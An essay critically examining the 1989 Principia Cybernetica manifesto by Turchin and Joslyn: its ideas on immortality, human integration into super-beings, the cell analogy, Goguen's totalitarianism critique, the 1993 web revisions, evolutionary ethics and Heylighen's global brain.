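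Death probably also helps culture in some ways. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win largely because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. An immortal professor could hold her post and teach the same mistakes for centuries. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality*, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen wrote that evolution would be more efficient if knowledge made way "only for more adequate knowledge". But people would have to judge which knowledge is more adequate, and if nobody died, believers in old ideas would greatly outnumber newcomers. Death removes good ideas along with bad ones, however, and fixed terms of office would open positions to newcomers without anyone having to die.

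Turchin and Joslyn would probably reply that immortal people would change their minds. In Article 17 they write that immortality doesn't imply "frozen constancy", and they compare persons with genes, which have lasted since early life while constantly mutating. They add that the persons who evolve from us may be as different from us as we are from viruses, but that the "defining principle" of the person will probably stay the same. They don't explain what this principle is. If it is something as general as free creativity, a mortal woman's grandchildren preserve it too, and its survival gives her no reason to think that she will survive. If it includes her memories and convictions, keeping it would limit how far she could change, and she might well block new ideas after all.

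Even if evolution would go faster without death, it wouldn't follow that people should want to live forever. According to article 12, people freely choose their own highest values. *Will for immortality* agrees, and warns against the "naturalistic fallacy" of deducing human values from evolution. Yet two paragraphs later it calls the will to immortality "evolutionarily demanded". The two statements are compatible if the demand applies only to people who already want evolution to continue. The preface to the 1991 workbook makes that continuation the supreme value of the project's ethics. People who want it have a reason to keep creative minds alive, but that reason doesn't extend to someone who creates nothing new, and most of us would think her death just as bad. Article 15 gives a more ordinary reason, which I think most readers would find more persuasive: it is a shame to die with most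 of one's ideas unrealized and one's experience lost.

### Free integration and "human plankton"

Turchin and Joslyn think that probably only a small part of mankind will choose to merge into a super-being, and that the rest will live on as "human plankton". Article 18 compares life to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. It says that humans have seized control of the biosphere, but that simple organisms such as plankton still make up most of the living matter. Land plants actually make up most of it, though simple organisms do flourish. Turchin and Joslyn expect few people to choose integration because it "can only be free", it will require sacrifices, beginning with a great effort to develop science, and people differ in how much they want immortality.

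In article 19, Turchin and Joslyn predict that these people will be unable to compete, and that the integrated part will ultimately control the universe. Their argument is about space travel. At one per cent of the speed of light, a ship would take over 400 years, or about 17 generations, to reach the nearest star. They argue that people who make decisions must be rewarded for them, and mortal travellers would die before arriving. But immortality alone would solve this problem, without any connection between nervous systems. The argument is also hard to reconcile with article 14, where they credit probably all major creative feats to the hope of contributing to something that outlasts us. People with that hope might well set out on a voyage they would not live to finish.

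If the prediction is right, the freedom to refuse integration means much less. A farmer who is free to stay out of a cooperative that owns all the water in the valley doesn't have much of a choice. Turchin and Joslyn give the unintegrated majority no vote and no rights against the super-beings. The duty in article 10 to preserve the species would not protect them as individuals.

In Article 21, Turchin and Joslyn go further and call integration "an evolutionary necessity". They write that humanity will not survive if its goals are incompatible with integration, because "all that does not develop perishes". The plankton they mention is a counterexample, since simple organisms have continued to live in enormous numbers beside complex ones.

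### What happens to cells in a body

Turchin and Joslyn think humanity can reconcile integration with freedom because cells have already done something similar. In Article 21, they reuse an analogy from Turchin's first book to argue that, since cells go on metabolizing and dividing inside an organism, a super-being must preserve free creative action as "an inviolable foundation".

Biologists' work on multicellular life supports the analogy for metabolism but not for division. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) describes the green alga *Volvox carteri*, which has close single-celled relatives. The alga consists of 1,000 to 2,000 small body cells, which swim, and up to 16 large reproductive cells. The body cells cannot divide, which benefits the whole organism because cells of this kind swim poorly while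 dividing. They still have the machinery for reproducing, but a gene called *regA* suppresses it. In mutants whose *regA* doesn't work, the body cells first develop normally and then become reproductive.

Many human cells divide throughout life, but only to maintain the body. A skin cell produces only more skin cells, and its line ends when the person dies. Gao, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, treat body cells' loss of a direct role in reproduction as a key innovation of complex animals. Cells that escape the body's limits on division can cause cancer. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, list six kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on, including limits on division and controlled cell death, and explain cancer as the breakdown of this cooperation. A super-being that controlled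 creativity the way a body controls cell division would allow it where it was useful and suppress it elsewhere.

The analogy is even less encouraging about immortality, because in one experiment integration made the parts more likely to die. *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* (2014) discusses this experiment, in which researchers selected yeast for sinking quickly through liquid. The yeast evolved to grow in clusters, and soon afterwards its cells evolved a higher rate of programmed death. Dead cells help large clusters break up into new ones, which can increase the numbers of both clusters and cells.

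Cells can also become simpler. McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, found that the cells of animals and land plants had fewer types of parts than free-living cells. This fits his hypothesis that cells lose parts once the organism takes over the functions those parts performed.

How the parts come together also affects whether they stay independent. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, point out that cells have become unable to reproduce outside the group only where the group grows by division from a common ancestor. These cells compete little because they are genetically almost identical. Separate cells that gather into a group have conflicting interests, and such groups have stayed much simpler. A super-being formed by connecting unrelated adults would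 resemble these gathered groups, so its members would have a better chance of staying independent than an animal's cells, but the super-being would have a worse chance of becoming a single organism.

Members could still lose their independence gradually. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, simulated cells that could switch between living alone and living in groups. Single cells took longer to win back the population after conditions changed in their favour if mutations that helped cells in groups also made them less fit alone. With enough of these mutations, living alone was no longer an advantage in any conditions. Similarly, someone who freely joined a super-being might be unable to manage without it after years of relying on shared memories. Turchin and Joslyn insist that people must be free to join, but don't say whether they could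 leave.

Turchin and Joslyn could fairly answer that people need not copy biology. In article 9, conscious effort takes over from natural selection, so people might design a super-being that protected its members far better than a body protects its cells. But then the body is no longer evidence that integration and freedom are compatible, and is more useful as an example of what the designers should avoid.

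### Goguen's charge of totalitarianism

Joseph Goguen was the manifesto's most outspoken critic on CYBSYS-L. According to Heylighen and Joslyn's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (1993), on Principia Cybernetica Web, he took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. Turchin and Joslyn replied that human freedom was essential to their philosophy and that they used the words in an abstract, technical sense. They added that a new level of control increases a system's freedom.

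The appeal to technical meanings doesn't help much, because article 3 defines control as a will limiting a system's freedom. The claim that control increases freedom is better, but it is about the whole system. In *Creative immortality*, Turchin called levels of control "amplifiers of freedom" and explained that a metasystem "vastly expands the effects of its free choices". When a state forms an army, it expands the effects of its own choices, while the conscripts lose freedom. Sometimes the parts gain too, as when a violinist joins an orchestra and can play symphonies, but she can resign and a conscript can't.

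The manifesto rejects coercion. Turchin and Joslyn write in Article 18 that integration can only be free, and in Article 21 they call freedom "the essence of life" and totalitarianism an evolutionary dead end. Turchin had lost his job and had to leave his country for opposing a totalitarian state, so he is unlikely to have wanted another.

Goguen had better grounds for worrying about power. "Human plankton" and "battlefield", article 19's word for the cosmos, are not technical terms. Together, articles 18 and 19 describe a future in which a small minority controls a majority that has never agreed to it. That would be an oligarchy, even if everyone in the minority had joined freely. Article 21 offers the majority little protection, because it requires the super-being to preserve the freedom of its own members, whose creativity drives evolution, but not that of the people outside.

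## How Principia Cybernetica's Web pages revised the manifesto

Turchin and Joslyn expected others to correct and add to their philosophy. In *First public introduction of the Principia Cybernetica Project* (1989), they planned a network of linked texts, or nodes, each of which could be as short as a definition or as long as a book. Consensus nodes would contain ideas that the contributors and the editorial board shared. Individual contributions would develop those ideas in a similar spirit without needing everyone's agreement, and discussion nodes would contain criticism, defences and new ideas.

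### The goals and the dispute over consensus

The project had 13 goals. Most were practical, such as letting researchers in different places write together and letting readers take the material in any order and at any depth. Others were to unify the terms that different disciplines use and to help experts agree on what words mean. Joslyn and Turchin knew that experts sometimes wouldn't agree. If one contributor asserted P, another asserted not-P and neither gave way, the project would include "P or not P", which they called a "null consensus".

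In ordinary logic, "P or not P" is true whatever P is, so it commits nobody to anything. But Joslyn and Turchin also wanted contributors to do something more useful and describe the conditions in which each usage arises. For example, some researchers equate "information" with high entropy, or disorder, and others with low entropy. The first group may be thinking of messages, since a random string of letters takes more bits to transmit than English prose of the same length. The second may be thinking of the order in a living cell. Explaining this difference leaves the two groups with much less to argue about.

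Joseph Goguen, who had attacked the manifesto's talk of control, also objected to seeking consensus. He held that all opinions are valuable and that nobody should privilege one viewpoint. Heylighen and Joslyn report on Principia Cybernetica Web that other critics, mostly postmodernists and social constructivists, made similar objections and stressed that creativity comes from a variety of opinions. The editors replied that variety produces something new only when people with different opinions confront each other, and that people who don't try to agree will stick to their original opinions. They didn't expect complete agreement in the foreseeable future, and a dissenter could always add a discussion node. Gordon Pask, himself a leading social constructivist, welcomed the project enthusiastically.

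I think the editors were right about creativity, but they did favor one viewpoint. Heylighen (2000), in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, explained that the pages closest to the site's entrance needed the strictest quality control because most visitors would read them. Critics could publish freely in discussion nodes, but these were comments attached to someone else's page, so the editors' philosophy was still the main text. Any encyclopedia has to make such choices, because without them readers would struggle to find the careful contributions among the careless ones.

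Heylighen joined the editorial board in spring 1990, and the philosophy soon changed. The organizers named processes as the basic entities of their metaphysics and the continuation of evolution as their supreme value in the call for papers for the project's first workshop, circulated as the Humanist Discussion Group's *Principia Cybernetica Workshop* (1990). The website opened in July 1993. According to the project's history on Principia Cybernetica Web, the site ran on the first Web server in Belgium and received about 8,000 requests a day by 1998.

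### Rewriting the forecast

In August 1993 the three editors reworked the manifesto's articles on integration into the Principia Cybernetica Web page *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*. They copied much of the text word for word, so the page's differences from the site's copy of the manifesto are easy to find.

| Subject | Manifesto, 1989 | Web page, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integration | People connect their nervous systems to each other | People connect their nervous systems to machines and to each other |
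| The result | Human super-beings | Either a society ("super-being") or individuals ("meta-beings") |
| People who don't integrate | They live on as "human plankton" and cannot compete | No forecast; "human plankton" appears only in the question about long space voyages |
| The cosmos | "the battlefield" | "the arena for evolution" |
| Control of the universe | The integrated part of humanity | The integrated part of humanity |
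| Need for integration | "An evolutionary necessity" | No such claim |

The editors had concluded from the debate with Goguen that they needed to word their ideas more carefully, and some of these changes affect only the wording. They still expected a small part of mankind to control the universe and "conquer" outer space. Even if nobody calls the rest of mankind plankton, they will presumably have lost the competition if that happens.

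Cutting the claim that integration is necessary mattered more, because it fit poorly with the promise that integration would be free. But the editors cut most of article 21 along with it, including the manifesto's only mention of totalitarianism, which they might have wanted to keep after Goguen's attack. They also cut the comparison with cells but kept the sentence that calls free creative action the "biological function" of human beings, which is rather puzzling without that comparison.

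The biggest change was to leave open whether the immortal systems would be individuals or a society. Suppose a woman spends decades moving her memories and habits of thought onto computers attached to her brain, and the computers carry on when the brain dies. She would be a meta-being. Because she would not have merged with anyone, the surviving system would be hers alone, and she would have less reason to worry about losing her freedom. But if meta-beings are possible, it is unclear why only "integrated" people could travel to the stars, as the editors still claimed. They marked the page "Node to be completed".

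They described a possible route to such a merger on the page about cybernetic immortality, which Principia Cybernetica Web dates to 1993, with changes in 1997. The page repeats most of articles 15 and 20 but omits article 16's argument that death has become an evolutionary absurdity. The editors added "uploading", the transfer of a person's mental organization to a computer. They imagined a computer that worked so closely with its user that it learned to anticipate her every reaction, until separating the two became meaningless. If she then died, the computer might carry on as if nothing had happened.

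Predicting someone's reactions isn't enough to keep her alive. A man who has been married for forty years may know exactly what his wife will say about the neighbours, but she won't live on in his head after she dies. The editors have a better argument if the computer has been doing part of the woman's thinking, because then some of the organization that makes her who she is already lies outside her brain. The difficult question is how much of it would have to be outside her brain for her to survive.

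### Actions in place of wills

The editors called their whole philosophy Metasystem Transition Theory. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* credits the manifesto with the first formulation of the theory's basic tenets. But the later theory begins with actions, whereas in 1989 Turchin and Joslyn began with things that have freedom and inferred that a will must choose among the possibilities.

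Heylighen's examples of an elementary action were the decay of a radioactive particle and the bonding of two atoms into a molecule. A process is a sequence of such actions. Processes combine components at random, and the stable combinations last and become the components of larger systems. Heylighen wrote that one can assign an agent to every action, or label it with one. Such a label is much weaker than the will in article 3. He also ruled out guidance by any force beyond physics, so the manifesto's idea that metasystem transitions come from "above" has no obvious place in his account.

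Heylighen went further and treated the fundamental laws of physics as products of variation and selection. The only foundation he accepted was his tautology that fit systems survive. But this principle doesn't determine which systems are fit. The laws of physics explain why two hydrogen atoms form a stable molecule and two helium atoms normally don't. If those laws also evolved, something other than a tautology must have determined which laws were stable.

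The Web pages made fewer changes to the manifesto's theory of knowledge. Heylighen kept the idea of a model as a recursive generator of predictions and added that the environment selects among models. This clarifies article 2's claim that knowledge is both subjective and objective. A farmer builds a model of the weather for her own purposes, but if she keeps losing crops because of it, she will probably replace it.

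Article 4, on God, also appears almost word for word on Principia Cybernetica Web, but with "might be seen as" where the manifesto has "is". Principia Cybernetica Web says that choosing between pantheism, atheism and agnosticism is more a matter of taste than of logic, because the three seem equivalent in most practical respects. An atheist would therefore have little reason to dispute this version of pantheism, whereas most atheists would reject the manifesto's.

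### Evolution as the supreme value

The manifesto based its ultimate values on immortality, although Article 10 also made it a duty to maximize the potential for further evolution. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, the editors took survival as the primary value and argued that it requires constant innovation, because those who stop innovating eventually lose to those who don't. They concluded that the ultimate good is the continuation of evolution. In the site's *Ethics*, Heylighen and Turchin treated immortality as one goal among several, alongside self-actualization, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term for fully developing one's potential. They also proposed finding out which conditions correlate with happiness around the world, and expected these to include health, wealth, safety, equality and freedom.

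This ethics is more humane than the manifesto's, and it has a place for ordinary people. The editors thought it largely agreed with utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and differed mainly in its time-scale. They imagined giving everyone drugs that produced perfect but unsustainable happiness, and said this would conflict with evolutionary values. But utilitarians who care about future people would reject it too. A better test would be a choice between a very long, miserable future for humanity and a shorter, happy one. An ethics of survival favours the long one, and I doubt many people would agree.

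Heylighen and Turchin were also less confident about freedom than Turchin and Joslyn had been in the manifesto. Article 21 presents the conflict between integration and freedom as one that evolution has already solved for cells. On the ethics page, they called the conflict between the survival of individuals, society and the planet the "main remaining problem". What is best for a part is often bad for the whole, as when each fishing crew takes as much as it can and the fish stock collapses. They asked for a careful analysis of how the levels interact but did not claim to have one.

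### The global brain

Heylighen described a form of integration that did not require surgery. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, which he first wrote in 1996, develops the manifesto's comparison of society with a multicellular body. In his comparison, factories digest raw materials, roads carry the products like arteries, and the computer network is a nervous system, which he expected to become an intelligent "global brain". Anyone with an internet connection could take part, so this kind of integration would not be limited to the few people who most wanted immortality.

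Principia Cybernetica Web's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* compares links between pages to associations between concepts in memory. With Johan Bollen, the project's research assistant, Heylighen designed a website that could learn such associations. If many readers who opened a page on ageing soon opened one on genes, the link between the two grew stronger, while links that readers seldom used gradually disappeared. Each page showed only its strongest links. The method worked on experimental networks, and in 2000 Heylighen said he was extending it to the whole site. Its intelligence is modest, since it records which pages readers open but not whether what they find there is true.

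Heylighen knew that many people saw totalitarianism in the idea of a superorganism, and he replied that further integration would increase individual freedom and diversity. *The Global Superorganism* (2007) makes the same forecast and adds that hierarchies will decline, a striking prediction from a tradition that began with control hierarchies. Heylighen's biological comparisons are less reassuring. He likened people today to the cells of slime moulds and sponges, which can live alone or together, and contrasted them with ants, whose individual activities make sense only as part of the colony's. If integration makes people more like ants, they will find it harder to leave the superorganism.

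Members of the project's Global Brain Group worried about this too. In *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, Goertzel (2000) quotes a November 1999 exchange in which Leor Gruendlinger wanted to keep his autonomy, "or at least lose it in stages", before becoming part of a brain that might kill him because of a bug. Steve Wishnevsky answered that people had lived inside larger consciousnesses for thousands of years, in the form of bureaucracies, churches and empires. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought a bureaucracy was much less intensely conscious than a person, and that the real question was how much control the new system would have.

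### Definitions the editors couldn't agree on

The editors applied their rule about disagreements to themselves. *Systems Concepts* (Joslyn, Heylighen and Bollen, 1992) explains that when they couldn't agree on a definition, they split the concept and labelled each version with its authors' initials. "T-distinction" is Turchin's and "HJ-distinction" is Heylighen and Joslyn's. *HJ- Distinction* (Heylighen and Turchin, 1994) makes difference itself a basic category, but adds that one can also regard a distinction as an action. So the editors had not fully settled what their most basic entities were.

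"Control" also has several definitions. Turchin's 1991 definition, on Principia Cybernetica Web, requires information to flow from a system to its controller, which then alters the system. By this definition, a mathematician controls a theory when she examines it and builds further theories from what she learns. The editors wrote a more general definition in 1996, and Turchin's now appears under the heading "Other Definitions of Control".

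They disagreed even about the metasystem transition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"*, which introduces the 1995 issue of *World Futures*, Heylighen and Joslyn admit that many of its topics still lack a consensus and that Heylighen's definition of the transition differs from Turchin's. Turchin's definition requires one or more copies of a system to come under a new controller. Heylighen defined a system by constraint, meaning that its parts do only some of the things they could do. A metasystem exists when this constraint can vary and something constrains how it varies. For example, an animal with a fixed reflex always pulls back from a touch, but an animal that learns can change its response, and its experience limits which changes it makes. Learning therefore forms a metasystem over reflexes.

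Heylighen also described metasystem transitions as periods of faster change within a continuous growth of variety. This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's phrase "quantum of evolution", which suggests a jump. But in his 2000 review he called such transitions discontinuous, so he may not have settled on one view.

### How well the project did

In October 1994 Heylighen and Joslyn assessed their own work in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Progress Report*. They gave themselves one point for each goal met and half a point for each goal partly met, and scored 9 out of 13, or 69 per cent. The World Wide Web had solved most of their technical problems. They gave themselves no points for making the relations between terms explicit, unifying terminology or supporting mathematical notation, and half a point for helping experts towards a consensus, which they called "still quite far away".

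Principia Cybernetica marked itself generously. It gave itself a full point for bibliographical and historical reference because hypertext made this easy, while admitting that the lists and overviews hardly existed. It also acknowledged that the goals were mostly about form. It judged the philosophy itself to be broad but incomplete, and free of obvious contradictions.

By 2000 the site had about 2,000 documents, including some 500 nodes the editors had selected and about as many discussion nodes. Heylighen was disappointed by how few of the selected nodes came from outside the editorial board, which never grew beyond its three members. Specialists got no academic credit for contributing, and many of the people who wanted a complete world view had already invented their own, often with little connection to science. Goguen had feared that the search for consensus would push other opinions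 aside, but the editors published them readily. They found few people who wanted to build the same philosophy.

Goertzel liked the site but wrote that it had "not really sparked a renaissance of cybernetic philosophy". He thought that its ideas were basically the ones it had started with, although the editors had explained some of them better, and that only the global brain had developed much further. The dates support him, because the workshop's organizers had already proposed processes as basic entities and evolution as the supreme value in their call for papers of December 1990, more than two years before the website opened. They had also listed super-beings and meta-beings among the topics to discuss.

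### The project today

Turchin died in 2010, and Goertzel dedicated *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) to him. In *Francis Heylighen*, the biography on his research centre's website, Heylighen describes the project as "essentially dormant" since then. Principia Cybernetica Web is still online, and its home page still presents the project as an international organization that aims to develop a complete philosophy. Under its page on the metasystem transition, the site lists "Control hierarchy" and "MST as the quantum of evolution", two of the manifesto's central ideas, as "[empty]", the editors' mark for a node with no text yet.

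Heylighen continues the work at the Free University of Brussels, where he directs research at the Center Leo Apostel and its group on evolution, complexity and cognition. He still begins with actions and still expects a metasystem transition to a global brain. He now uses a mathematical formalism called chemical organization theory to model systems as self-maintaining networks of processes. He has also worked on ageing and life extension.

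The International Society for the Systems Sciences still quotes the manifesto's definition of the metasystem transition in an online catalogue of concepts. The entry, *Metasystem Transition (Turchin)*, includes the statement that the transition must come from "above".
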